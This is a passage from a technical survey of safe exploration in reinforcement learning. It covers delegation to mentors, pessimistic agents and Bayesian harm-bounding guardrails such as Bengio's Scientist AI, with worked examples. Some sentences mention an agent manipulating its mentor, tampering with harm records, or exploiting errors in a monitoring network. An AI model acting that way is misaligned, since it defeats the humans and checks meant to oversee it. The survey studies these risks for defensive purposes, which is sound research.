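Plaut (2025) points out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that a capable mentor may be expensive or unavailable. He studies agents that have no mentor but may abstain from acting when a situation looks unfamiliar. The conflict between exploration and safety remains in that setting, and he proves two negative results about it.

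### What this means for results that assume ergodicity

In an ergodic environment, an asymptotically optimal agent still tries everything and keeps returning to the worst states, but it can always leave them.

Cohen and Hutter conclude that their theorem helps to justify the ergodicity assumption, because it shows how poor a learner's prospects are without that assumption. They also conclude that the theorem casts doubt on how far results that rely on ergodicity apply to the real world. An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse under other noise distributions, but one designed for ergodic environments may fail catastrophically in non-ergodic ones, because the assumption excludes the permanent losses that matter there.

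Researchers already knew that agents designed for sublinear regret in ergodic MDPs fall into traps if there are any. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments also ends up destroyed or disabled, even though asymptotic optimality had seemed a more modest goal because it doesn't count past mistakes. Cohen and Hutter don't expect this problem to disappear as AI improves. They think it might if their result held only for finite MDPs, but the result is more general.

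One response is to make the ergodicity assumption true for a while. Cohen and Hutter compare this to bringing up children. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not its neck. By the time it grows up, it should know enough to recognise which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate. An AI agent could likewise be trained where every error is reversible. Plaut and colleagues argue that this will not be enough, because a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet new situations once it leaves the lab. They want the agent to recognise such situations and ask for help.

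## Delegating risky actions in a finite environment with traps

An agent can achieve sublinear regret despite traps if a mentor sometimes acts in its place. Kosoy proved this in 2019 for an agent that can delegate any single action to the mentor, a setting that Clouse had called "ask for help" in 1997. As far as she knew, hers was the first regret bound for this setting. Her agent samples hypotheses from its posterior, like PSRL, but without resets. It delegates whenever it isn't sure that its chosen action is safe, and it can eventually get far more reward than the mentor does.

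### The sane mentor

The environment is an MDP with finitely many states and actions. The agent knows the reward in each state but not the transition probabilities. It starts with $N$ equally likely hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis specifies both the transition probabilities and the mentor's policy.

At each step the agent either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the mentor chooses an action, which has the same effect as if the agent had taken it, and the agent sees both the action and the new state.

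Kosoy calls a mentor $\varepsilon$-sane for an MDP if two things hold in every state:

- The mentor takes only safe actions, meaning those with the highest $Q^0$, and so never enters a trap.
- With probability greater than $\varepsilon$, the mentor takes an action that is optimal for an agent that looks far enough ahead.

The mentor in each hypothesis must be $\varepsilon$-sane for that hypothesis's MDP. This definition requires the mentor to avoid traps but requires little else. For example, a bandit has no traps, so a mentor who pulls levers at random is sane. An agent that always delegated to this mentor would have linear regret, so the agent has to learn to act for itself.

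### When the agent delegates

The agent divides time into intervals of $\tau$ steps and has a threshold $\eta$ for dropping unlikely hypotheses. It proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis from its posterior and adopts a policy that is optimal in the long run if that hypothesis is true.
2. At each step, it checks the action it wants against every hypothesis it still considers. If the mentor might take that action under all of them, the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
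3. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, if it delegated, the mentor's choice.
4. It drops every hypothesis whose probability is now below $\eta$. If this includes the one it drew, it takes any action that passes the check until the interval ends, and delegates if there is none.

Since a sane mentor takes only safe actions, any action that passes the check is safe as long as the agent has not dropped the true hypothesis. The expanding safety envelope applies the same idea to lists of safe actions, but it fails when no action is on every list, whereas Kosoy's agent can delegate in that case.

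### A machine with two speeds

Suppose an agent runs a machine that is either sturdy or fragile, with equal probability. At each step it can press "slow" or "fast".

| Button | If the machine is sturdy | Mentor's choice if sturdy | If the machine is fragile | Mentor's choice if fragile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Reward 0.5 | 80% | Reward 0.5 | 100% |
| Fast | Reward 1 | 20% | Breaks, reward 0 forever | Never |

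Without a mentor, no learner can have sublinear regret on both the fragile and the sturdy machine, because pressing "fast" ruins the fragile one and never pressing it loses 0.5 per step on the sturdy one. The mentor is sane in both cases for $\varepsilon=0.1$. On the sturdy machine, pressing "slow" wastes reward but isn't a trap, because the mentor can press "fast" later.

Let $\tau=10$ and $\eta=0.1$. If the agent first draws "fragile", it plans to press "slow". The mentor might press "slow" under either hypothesis, so the agent presses it without asking. After ten steps, the agent has learned nothing and draws again.

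If the agent draws "sturdy", it plans to press "fast". A mentor with a fragile machine would never do this, so the agent delegates. Suppose the mentor presses "slow". The mentor does this with probability 0.8 if the machine is sturdy and 1 if it is fragile, so the probability of "sturdy" falls from 0.5 to $0.8/1.8\approx0.44$. The agent still plans to press "fast", so it delegates again. If the mentor now presses "fast", the machine can't be fragile, and the agent presses "fast" itself from then on. It earns 1 per step, while the mentor would earn an average of $0.2\times1+0.8\times0.5=0.6$.

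The agent outperforms the mentor because it needs to see the mentor take the good action only once to know that the action is safe. It uses its own hypotheses to work out how much reward the action brings, so it doesn't have to copy how often the mentor takes it.

If the mentor presses "slow" ten times in a row, the probability of "sturdy" falls to 0.097. The agent drops this hypothesis and presses "slow" forever, which is the best policy for a fragile machine. Without the threshold, an agent with a fragile machine would never stop drawing "sturdy" and asking the mentor, though it would do so less and less often.

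### The price of dropping a hypothesis

The agent may discard the true hypothesis. If the machine is sturdy, the mentor presses "slow" ten times in a row with probability $0.8^{10}=0.107$, and the agent then loses 0.5 per step permanently. This adds 0.054 to its expected regret per step, no matter how far ahead it plans.

The agent can also drop a hypothesis that is true. Suppose that at slow speed a warning light flashes in half of all steps on a fragile machine and never on a sturdy one. The agent draws "fragile", presses "slow" four times and sees no flash. The probability of "fragile" is now $1/17$, or 0.059, so the agent drops it. Pressing "fast" now passes the check, although the agent has never seen the mentor do it. On a fragile machine, the light stays off for all four steps one time in 16, and the agent then presses "fast" and breaks the machine.

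Kosoy describes this as taking calculated risks. Averaged over the prior, the probability that the agent ever drops the true hypothesis is at most $\eta(N-1)$. With $\eta=0.01$, the agent would wait for seven steps without a flash, which happens on one fragile machine in 128. But a lower threshold makes the agent delegate for longer. With no warning light, it would drop "sturdy" after 21 delegations instead of ten.

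### Where the bound comes from

Up to a constant, Kosoy bounds the agent's average regret over the $N$ hypotheses, normalised to lie between 0 and 1, by

$$\eta N+\frac{b}{\tau}+\sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\tau\ln N}{\eta}}+\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\tau\ln N}{\eta^2}\Big(\frac1\varepsilon+|A|\Big).$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of actions and $b$ measures how much total reward a mistake can cost if it is not fatal, averaged over the hypotheses. It is closely related to the bias span. Each term covers a different source of loss:

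- $\eta N$ is the risk of dropping the truth, after which the agent may lose everything.
- $b/\tau$ is the cost of changing policy every $\tau$ steps, since each interval may end in a state that is up to about $b$ units of reward worse.
- The square root is the cost of following policies for the wrong hypotheses. If the rewards in an interval would be the same whichever hypothesis is true, the policy the agent drew is optimal anyway. If not, the agent learns something from them.
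- The last term is the cost of delegating to a mentor who may choose badly.

Kosoy bounds the number of delegations by measuring how much the agent learns from each one. The agent delegates when it has drawn a hypothesis under which the mentor takes the action with probability above $\varepsilon$, but still considers another under which the mentor never takes it, and both have posterior probability of at least $\eta$. Whether or not the mentor takes the action, the agent gets evidence about which hypothesis is true, and the expected gain in information is at least of order $\eta\varepsilon$. A similar argument applies when the agent has dropped the hypothesis it drew and no action passes the check. The agent's initial uncertainty is $\ln N$, so it delegates at most about $\ln N/(\eta\varepsilon)$ times. For the machine, this is $0.69/(0.1\times0.1)=69$, ignoring constants, while the actual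 maximum is ten.

The loss from delegation contains a second factor of $1/\eta$ because the proof compares the agent with one that has drawn the true hypothesis, which the agent itself may draw with probability as low as $\eta$.

The designer chooses $\eta$ and $\tau$ to balance these losses. If $\eta$ shrinks as $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and $\tau$ grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, all four terms are of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$. Ignoring all other factors, $\gamma=0.9999$ gives $\eta=0.1$ and $\tau=10$. The normalised regret is then of order 0.1, which is about 1,000 units of reward because $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 10,000 steps. The number of delegations is of order 10.

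### How the bound depends on the hypotheses and the mentor

With these choices, the regret under any single hypothesis is at most a constant times

$$\Big[N^6\ln N\,\Big(\frac1\varepsilon+|A|\Big)(b+1)\Big]^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4},$$

provided that $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. The number of delegations is of order

$$\Big[N^6(\ln N)^3\Big(\frac1\varepsilon+|A|\Big)^3\Big]^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$$

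with high probability. Both grow roughly as $N^{3/2}$, which includes the usual factor of $N$ for a worst-case bound. Doubling the number of hypotheses therefore multiplies both bounds by about 2.8, and keeping the regret bound unchanged takes a horizon at least 64 times as long.

A mentor who rarely takes the best action increases the number of delegations more than the regret bound. When $1/\varepsilon$ is much larger than $|A|$, dividing $\varepsilon$ by 16 doubles the regret bound but multiplies the number of delegations by eight.

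The bound is weak at realistic horizons. For the machine, $b$ is at most 0.5, and with a constant of 1 the regret bound at $\gamma=0.9999$ is 0.53. With ten hypotheses and everything else unchanged, the bound is 8, which is useless because regret cannot exceed 1. This bound falls below 1 only when the horizon exceeds 41 million steps. Because of the fourth root, making the bound ten times smaller requires a horizon 10,000 times as long.

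### A mentor who makes mistakes

No person can promise never to enter a trap, and the 2019 algorithm can fail badly when the mentor has even a tiny rate of error. Its check tests only whether the mentor's probability of taking an action is zero. Suppose that a mentor with a fragile machine presses "fast" by mistake once in a billion steps, and that the agent's hypothesis includes this. Pressing "fast" then passes the check under both hypotheses, so the agent presses it without asking as soon as it draws "sturdy", which takes ten steps on average, and breaks the machine. The mentor alone would have kept the machine running for about a billion steps. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes a sane mentor, meaning one who never enters a trap.

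Kosoy's first version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), does allow errors. It covers general environments, not only MDPs, and a countable class of hypotheses. Only the mentor sees the rewards. The agent delegates when every action has an expected loss above a threshold, so it takes into account how likely a disaster is. However, the mentor must be more competent than a sane one and choose the optimal action more often than any other.

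A commenter objected that such a mentor takes every action with some positive probability, including those that lead to traps, so the agent would fall into a trap with positive probability and have linear regret. Kosoy replied that this would be true of a fixed policy, which loses about $pt$ over $t$ steps if it has probability $p$ of entering a trap. But in her setting both the agent's and the mentor's policies depend on the horizon $t$, and $p$ goes to zero as $t$ grows, so the loss $p(t)\,t$ is sublinear.

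In her example, one of three actions leads to a trap, and the other two give rewards of 0 and 1. The mentor's probability of choosing the trap must fall faster than $e^{-t^{2/3}}$, which for $t=1{,}000$ is $e^{-100}$, or about $10^{-44}$. The mentor can be almost indifferent between the two safe actions, choosing the better one only about 10% more often than the other. This mentor earns little more than half of the available reward, while the agent learns to take the best action and earns nearly all of it.

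The exponent $2/3$ comes from balancing two losses. If the agent acts alone whenever the expected loss is below a threshold proportional to $t^{-1/x}$, it loses up to about $t^{1-1/x}$ over $t$ steps from its own choices. It delegates at most about $t^{2/x}$ times and loses a roughly constant amount each time. The two bounds both equal $t^{2/3}$ at $x=3$. For a horizon of 10,000 steps, this means about 460 delegations, compared with 10 for the 2019 algorithm, ignoring constants in both cases.

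Kosoy's reply settles the mathematical objection, but it doesn't help much with human mentors, because there is no reason to expect their error rate to fall when the agent plans further ahead.

### What the mentor has to know

The mentor in these theorems in effect knows the true environment. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy calls this unrealistic but argues that one can't just drop the assumption, because the agent would again face pairs of environments like HeavenHell and its mirror image. She therefore also considers a mentor who has only beliefs about the environment. If the agent is right to regard these beliefs as well calibrated, it becomes Bayes-optimal with respect to them as its horizon grows, so it does about as well as anyone could with the mentor's knowledge.

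The mentor may also become unreliable. Someone could sabotage the mentor's communication channel, or the agent could manipulate the mentor. Kosoy calls such states corrupt. In the first version, the mentor has to avoid them as if the agent would do the worst possible thing afterwards. She considers this requirement much too strong, since by then the agent may have learned enough to notice the corruption and carry on alone.

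Kosoy (2017) introduced the sane mentor later that year in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, for finite MDPs in which the agent observes the rewards itself. She acknowledged that the requirement was still unrealistic for human mentors. In particular, it assumes that the mentor can already avoid every catastrophe, which made the theory unsuitable for her main interest, AI that helps to prevent catastrophes. If each step of delay carries a small risk of permanent disaster, any action that delays the remedy is a trap, and a sane mentor must never take it.

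One of the proofs assumes that every state is reachable from the starting state. This excludes only states that the agent could never enter, so it doesn't rule out traps. In HeavenHell, for example, both heaven and hell are reachable from the fork, although neither is reachable from the other. The assumption therefore doesn't restrict the result to ergodic MDPs, although Cohen commented on the post that it seemed to.

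### Fixed horizons and costly beliefs

The designer has to set $\eta$ and $\tau$ for a particular discount factor, so the theorem doesn't cover a single agent that performs well at every horizon. With $\gamma=0.9999$, the threshold is about 0.1, again ignoring constants. An agent with a horizon of 100 million steps needs a threshold of about 0.01, because a permanent mistake loses it 10,000 times as much reward. If it kept the threshold at 0.1, its risk of discarding the true hypothesis would not shrink, and its regret could be linear.

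The agent also needs an explicit list of hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues object that computing a posterior is intractable without strong assumptions, such as Kosoy's assumption of finitely many hypotheses. Even a finite list can be far too long. For example, if an agent in an MDP with ten states and four actions knows that each action in each state leads to one of two candidate states, there are $2^{40}$ hypotheses, or about a trillion, without counting different mentors. The factor $N^{3/2}$ in the regret bound is then about $10^{18}$. Kosoy expects that bounds in terms of the numbers of states and actions are possible but leaves them to future work.

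### Asking for a trial run

*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019) uses roll-outs instead of a mentor's advice. The learner specifies a policy and requests a roll-out, which is a record of what happens when someone runs that policy. At the fork in HeavenHell, a one-step roll-out would show where "left" leads. The source of the roll-outs doesn't need to know which actions are good, but there must be a way to test a policy without subjecting the learner to the outcome. Kosoy's method is meant for cases where this is difficult because no simulation is accurate enough, such as surgery or flying an expensive spaceship.

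In a large class of multichain MDPs, Maillard and colleagues prove that their "active regret" is of order $\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps and that the learner needs only about $\log T$ steps of roll-outs. Ignoring constants, for $T=10^8$ this gives a loss of 0.0001 per step and about 18 steps of roll-outs, while Kosoy's bounds for a horizon of the same length give a loss of 0.01 per step and 100 delegations. The comparison is only rough because, as Plaut and colleagues point out, the regret bound of Maillard and colleagues also contains a parameter that depends on the particular MDP. In grid worlds, the algorithm of Maillard and colleagues did better than R-Max and UCRL, two standard optimistic learners that have no access to help.

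Plaut and colleagues know of no other work that uses outside help to bound regret in multichain MDPs. Both methods require a finite number of states, so over a long enough run the agent could ask for help in every state.

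## Bayesian caution with a mentor in any computable environment

Kosoy's delegating agent needs a finite list of hypotheses about an environment with finitely many states. Cohen and Hutter designed two agents that also get help from a mentor but need neither restriction. The environment may depend on the whole history, may contain traps, and need only belong to a countable class, which can be as large as the class of all computable environments. One agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to the mentor. The other plans for the worst case among its plausible hypotheses. A third proposal, from Bengio and several co-authors, works without a mentor and vetoes any action that is too dangerous under some plausible hypothesis.

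### Mentee learns by watching

Mentee starts with one prior over environments and another over its mentor's possible policies. Most of the time it acts like AIXI, taking the action with the highest expected reward under its posterior. At every step, however, it may instead let the mentor choose, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn.

Let $G_m(h)$ be the information that Mentee expects to gain from $m$ steps under the mentor's control after history $h$. It measures how far those steps would shift Mentee's beliefs about the environment and the mentor. If two equally likely hypotheses remain and the mentor's next step would settle which is true, $G_1$ is one bit. The probability of deferring at step $t$ is

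$$\beta_t=\sum_{m\ge1}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\min\Big\{1,\frac{\eta}{m}\,G_m(h_{t-k})\Big\},$$

where the constant $\eta$ sets how readily Mentee defers. The weights add up to 1, so the probability never exceeds 1. The sum over $k$ counts stretches that could have begun up to $m-1$ steps ago. If ten steps with the mentor looked informative at the outset, they keep raising the probability of deferring until the ten steps are over, which gives Mentee a chance to see the whole stretch.

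Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, $\beta_t$ goes to zero and Mentee's policy $\pi^M$ eventually does at least as well as the mentor's policy $\pi^h$:

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\big[V^{\pi^M}_\mu(h_t)-V^{\pi^h}_\mu(h_t)\big]\ge0.$$

As with Inq, the first result depends on the priors having finite entropy, so that Mentee has only a finite amount to learn. If the $m$-step terms kept pushing the probability of deferring above some fixed $\varepsilon$, Mentee would each time expect a fixed amount of information from $m$ steps with the mentor, and would spend all $m$ steps with the mentor with probability at least $\varepsilon^m$. Over infinitely many repetitions, Mentee would gain infinite information. A continuous prior can allow this. If an agent starts with a uniform prior over the odds of a bandit lever, the $n$th pull yields about $1/(2n)$ units of information, and the total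 grows without limit.

The proof also limits how often Mentee defers, but the bound is loose. Suppose the priors have a total entropy of 100 bits, $\eta=0.1$, and the true environment and mentor have a joint prior weight of one in a million. The expected number of steps at which the one-step term exceeds 0.1 is then at most 500 million.

The second result requires Mentee to have a bounded effective horizon, as it does under geometric discounting. Once Mentee has nothing left to learn from following the mentor for any fixed number of steps, it predicts the outcome of those steps accurately. If those steps carry nearly all the discount weight, it also knows the value of the mentor's policy. It knows the value of its own policy too, because a Bayesian agent's forecasts of its own rewards become accurate. Since it picks the policy it values most, it cannot keep doing worse than the mentor. If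 the horizon kept lengthening, Mentee would always have longer stretches left to learn about.

### What Mentee's theorem leaves out

The theorem compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's current position, so, like asymptotic optimality, it doesn't count earlier mistakes. In HeavenHell, Mentee may go right, into hell, if it doesn't happen to defer at the first step.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee is not safe as a whole. It may generalise badly and destroy itself while pursuing reward. Deferring to the mentor also does not entirely replace Mentee's own exploration. In the earlier example with a doubtful action, Mentee would try that action at the first step, as the Bayes-optimal agent does, unless it happened to defer.

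The mentor must be unlikely to cause the disaster in question, but doesn't have to be good at the task or able to recognise every danger. A person may never carry out a long and harmful sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might still fail to see the harm in time to stop an agent that tried it.

### Mentee on the grid with traps

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on the same 10 by 10 grid where the asymptotically optimal agents fell into traps. A random walker that enters ten new cells there has only an 11% chance of avoiding all traps. The rewards came from dispensers at least five moves from the start, each of which gave 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. All the agents initially considered each cell equally likely to contain a wall, a dispenser, a trap or nothing. They used a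 discount factor of 0.99 and planned six steps ahead by sampling possible futures.

Over 20 simulations, Mentee had a higher average reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and its own mentor. It deferred to its mentor in 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 percentage points). Its probability of deferring fell slowly, and when the mentor led it away from a dispenser, it took a while to return. Several other random seeds gave similar results. This was an easy test of the idea, since the mentor never made a mistake about the one danger that mattered.

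### Planning for the worst plausible hypothesis

Mentee relies on its prior to keep it out of trouble when it acts alone. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that is cautious then as well. It ranks its hypotheses by posterior probability and takes them from the top until they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total. (This $\beta$ is a fixed setting, unrelated to Mentee's $\beta_t$.) Call this set $\mathcal M^\beta_t$. The agent follows the policy with the best worst case:

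$$\pi^\beta_t=\arg\max_\pi\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta_t}V^\pi_\nu(h_t).$$

This is the optimistic agent of Sunehag and Hutter with the maximum over hypotheses replaced by a minimum. Optimism makes an agent explore, while pessimism discourages anything new, so the agent needs a mentor to show it what else is possible. It decides whether to defer as follows:

1. It draws one environment and one model of the mentor from its posterior, and works out what that mentor would earn in that environment.
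2. It works out the worst-case value of its own policy and adds a random positive number, for example one between 0 and 2.
3. It defers if the first figure is higher than the second. It also defers if its worst-case value is 0, meaning that every policy might earn nothing at all.

Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the two-speed machine from the earlier example is sturdy. With $\beta=0.95$, the sturdy hypothesis is probable enough to be the only one in the set, so the agent presses "fast" and takes a 1% risk of ruin. With $\beta=0.995$, the set also includes the fragile hypothesis. The worst case for "fast" is then 0, so the agent presses "slow" for a guaranteed 0.5.

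Suppose the agent thinks the mentor is equally likely to press "fast" 20% of the time or never. The first kind of mentor would earn 0.6 per step on a sturdy machine, which is 0.1 more than the agent's worst case. The random number is below 0.1 one time in 20, so the agent defers at about one step in 40. If the mentor presses "fast" and the machine survives, the agent rules out the fragile hypothesis and runs the machine at full speed. If the mentor never presses it, the agent gradually learns this, stops deferring and stays at the slow speed forever.

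With probability 1, the value of the pessimistic policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. The proof assumes that true rewards never fall below some positive number, so that the agent can eventually rule out that every policy earns nothing. It also assumes that the true environment and the mentor's policy are in the agent's classes. As with Mentee, both values are measured from the agent's current position.

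### Respecting precedent

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. An event here is a fact about the history and the action just chosen, such as "the robot presses the red button". An accident that follows by chance has to be restated as the choice that risked it. For any such event $E$ that is simple enough to check, the probability that the agent is never the first to bring it about is at least

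$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

Either the mentor causes $E$ first or nobody does. The environment $\mu_E$ is identical to the true environment $\mu$ until $E$ happens, after which the reward is 0 forever. The constant $c_E$ is the prior weight of $\mu_E$ divided by the prior weight of $\mu$.

Until $E$ happens, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ fit the data equally well, so the posterior weight of $\mu_E$ stays at $c_E$ times that of $\mu$. The weight of the true environment $\mu$ is unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the weight of $\mu_E$ therefore probably stays above $1-\beta$, and the agent must keep $\mu_E$ in the set. Causing $E$ is worth 0 in $\mu_E$, so the agent chooses another action or, if none has a worst case above 0, defers to the mentor.

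A dogmatic prior controls AIXI with the same threat of hell, but it has to make AIXI almost certain that the threat is real. A pessimistic agent avoids the action even if it gives the threat a tiny probability. Its designers also don't have to describe the disaster or know which one to expect, because the prior already contains a rival environment for every event that is simple enough.

This requires $\beta$ to be extremely close to 1. Suppose the truth has a prior weight of 0.01 and the prior halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit of description. For an event that takes 20 bits to describe, $c_E$ is about one in a million. To be 99% sure that the agent won't cause this event first, $1-\beta$ must be $10^{-10}$. For every ten extra bits in the event's description, $1-\beta$ must be another thousand times smaller. A long period under the mentor's control beforehand would raise the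 weight of the truth. If that weight rose to one half, $1-\beta$ could be 50 times as large.

Cohen and Hutter name intractability as the drawback. The agent has to find the worst case over every hypothesis in its set, and the set can grow very quickly with $\beta$. If the $k$th hypothesis has a weight of $1/(k(k+1))$, covering 99% takes 100 hypotheses, while covering all but $10^{-10}$ takes ten billion. More pessimism also makes the agent miss more opportunities, because the theorem applies to good events as much as bad ones. For example, the agent won't be the first to press a button that cures a disease. Cohen and Hutter mention experiments by Gaskett in 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

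Even so, the agent doesn't just copy its mentor. Suppose the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, "heads" with a reward of 1 and "tails" with a reward of 1/2. Cohen and Hutter prove that, for any $\beta$, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half. Both actions have precedents, so the agent can prefer the better one. They also argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent should outperform human mentors on harder tasks, because people often miss patterns in their surroundings that are at least 99% certain to be real.

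### Several mentors and a rate

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, by Ebtekar and Cohen, gets similar results with a simpler design. The agent maximises expected reward but considers rewards as low as $-L$ possible, although true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once it expects high rewards, it has little to gain from novelty and much to lose. With $L=100$ and an expected reward of 0.9, it rejects any plan with more than about a 0.1% chance of leading to $-100$ forever, even if the plan would otherwise bring a reward of 1.

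A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value drops to $-1$ or below. At step $t$, the agent also hands control to a randomly chosen mentor for a stretch of time with probability $t^{-1/3}$. Ebtekar and Cohen count the steps, among the first $T$, at which the best mentor would do noticeably better from the agent's position. They prove that this count grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$ for any positive $\varepsilon$. Cohen and Hutter gave no rate for the pessimistic agent. Ebtekar and Cohen's safety bound is also tighter, since it doesn't depend on how complex the environment is.

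With $\gamma=0.99$, the mentors' scheduled stretches last 230 steps at step one million and still take up about 70% of the agent's time. At step one billion, they take up about a quarter.

### A veto for any plausible danger

In his talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, Bengio (2023) gave the example of a robot in front of two doors, with two theories that fit all its data equally well. Under the first theory, people die if the robot goes left, and it gets cake if it goes right. Under the second, there is cake on the left and nothing on the right. A robot that picks one theory at random and acts on it, as in posterior sampling, has a 25% chance of killing people. A robot that considers both theories goes right.

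*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a bound on the probability of harm. Its method checks the actions that another agent proposes and rejects those that are too risky. Harm is any yes-or-no event to which each theory assigns a probability. The true probability of harm is unknown because nobody knows which theory is true, but the method can search for a plausible theory that assigns harm at least as high a probability as the true theory does.

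The simpler version assumes that the data are i.i.d., meaning that all observations are independent draws from the same distribution. Let $P(\tau\mid D)$ be the posterior weight of theory $\tau$ given the data $D$, and $p_\tau(x)$ the probability of harm that it assigns to an action in context $x$. The cautious theory is the one with the largest product of the two:

$$\tilde\tau=\arg\max_\tau P(\tau\mid D)\,p_\tau(x).$$

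With probability 1, there is some number of observations after which $p_{\tilde\tau}(x)$ is always at least as high as the true probability of harm. This is because, with enough i.i.d. data, the true theory has the largest posterior weight, so any other theory with a larger product of posterior weight and harm probability must assign a higher probability of harm.

Suppose theory A has a weight of 0.9 and predicts a 1% risk of harm, while theory B has a weight of 0.1 and predicts a 50% risk. The products of weight and risk are 0.009 and 0.05, so B is the cautious theory and the bound is 50%. The average forecast is only 5.9%, so a 10% limit would allow the action if applied to the average but block it if applied to the bound. Once the weight of B falls to 0.01, A has the larger product and the bound drops to 1%. If B is true, this bound is much too low. The theorem rules that out only after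 enough data, and it doesn't specify how much.

### When the agent's actions shape the data

An agent's actions affect what it observes, so its data are not i.i.d. The general version therefore relies on the weaker fact behind Hutter's theorem, that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior weight of the true environment never falls below $\delta w^*$, where $w^*$ is its prior weight.

One can use it by ranking the theories by posterior weight and keeping each theory whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. If $\alpha<\delta w^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory is always among those kept. The highest probability of harm that any kept theory assigns is therefore an upper bound on the true probability of harm, at every step and for every action.

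For $w^*=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0005. In the example, theory B now stays in the set until its weight falls to about 0.05%, and until then the bound stays at 50%. Bengio and colleagues also give a cruder bound, which divides the largest product of weight and harm by $\delta w^*$. Here that multiplies the product by 2,000, so even a product of 0.001 gives a bound of 2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

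Neither version requires ergodicity or makes the agent learn. At the fork in HeavenHell, each direction leads to certain harm under one of the two hypotheses, so the method rejects both. The method keeps the agent out of hell only if the agent can do nothing without causing harm.

Harm may also be recorded wrongly. One theory may define harm as what actually happened, and another as what the records show. The two agree while the records are accurate, so no earlier data favour the right one. With a small enough $\alpha$, both very probably stay in the set, and the method can then block the first attempt to tamper with the records if the first theory counts tampering as harm. After tampering succeeds, the false records count as evidence for the wrong theory.

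### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds on a bandit with ten levers that explodes if a single reward is too high. Ten unknown yes-or-no features determine the average rewards, so there are 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at first. Each game lasts at most 25 pulls and ends early if the bandit explodes or the safety check rejects every lever. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting and compared both bounds with a check that uses the average forecast and one that knows the true theory.

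The general bound's performance depended heavily on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rejected few levers and the bandit often exploded. With $\alpha$ near 0, it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the average forecast, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse. The i.i.d. bound, whose assumptions don't hold here, was also very cautious. For a 95% guarantee in this game, $\alpha$ must be below $0.05/1{,}024$, or about 0.00005, which is in the overcautious range.

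Larger values of $\alpha$ looked better than they were. The bound was at or above the true risk far more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for levers that were not very dangerous. For levers with a 50% risk of explosion, the bound was usually too low. Even the check that used the true risks allowed many explosions when it accepted risks of up to 10% per pull, because 25 pulls at 10% each carry a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

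Bengio and colleagues list six open problems:

- Nobody has shown how to limit overcaution. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.
- The posterior is hard to compute.
- So is the search for the cautious theory, which has to happen while the agent waits.
- A complete theory of the data is too large to handle, so the method should work with partial explanations.
- Someone has to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into an event with a probability.
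- A neural network that estimates the bound will make errors, and the agent may learn to exploit them.

### From the bound to a trained predictor

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that the approach should become safer with more computing power, because more computation brings the estimates closer to the true posterior without new data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses this idea to propose a "Scientist AI", which weighs many theories by how simple they are and how well they fit the data, instead of confidently committing to one that may be wrong.

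The latest step is a safety argument for the part of that system that makes predictions. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) consider a network that is trained to approximate the posterior and is never rewarded for the effects of its answers. They prove that, under assumptions about the training process, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training favours that. LawZero, the organisation behind the work, wants to use the predictor to check other AI systems and block harmful actions.

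The 2024 bound relates the exact posterior to the truth, but nobody can compute the exact posterior. The 2026 paper addresses how far a trained network is from the posterior, and it measures safety only relative to the posterior. An honest predictor can miss a danger that nothing in the data suggests, and the paper explicitly excludes such honest mistakes from its scope.

### What each proposal needs

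| Proposal | What it guarantees | Role of the mentor | What it has to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | At least the mentor's value in the long run | Does the exploring and must avoid disasters | Best policy under the full posterior, and expected information |
| Pessimistic agent | The same, and probably no simple event for the first time unless the mentor causes it | Sets precedents and must avoid disasters | Worst case over nearly all the posterior |
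| Harm bound | Probably no underestimate of the risk of harm | None, but needs a definition of harm and a safe way to do nothing | Posterior, and the most cautious plausible theory |

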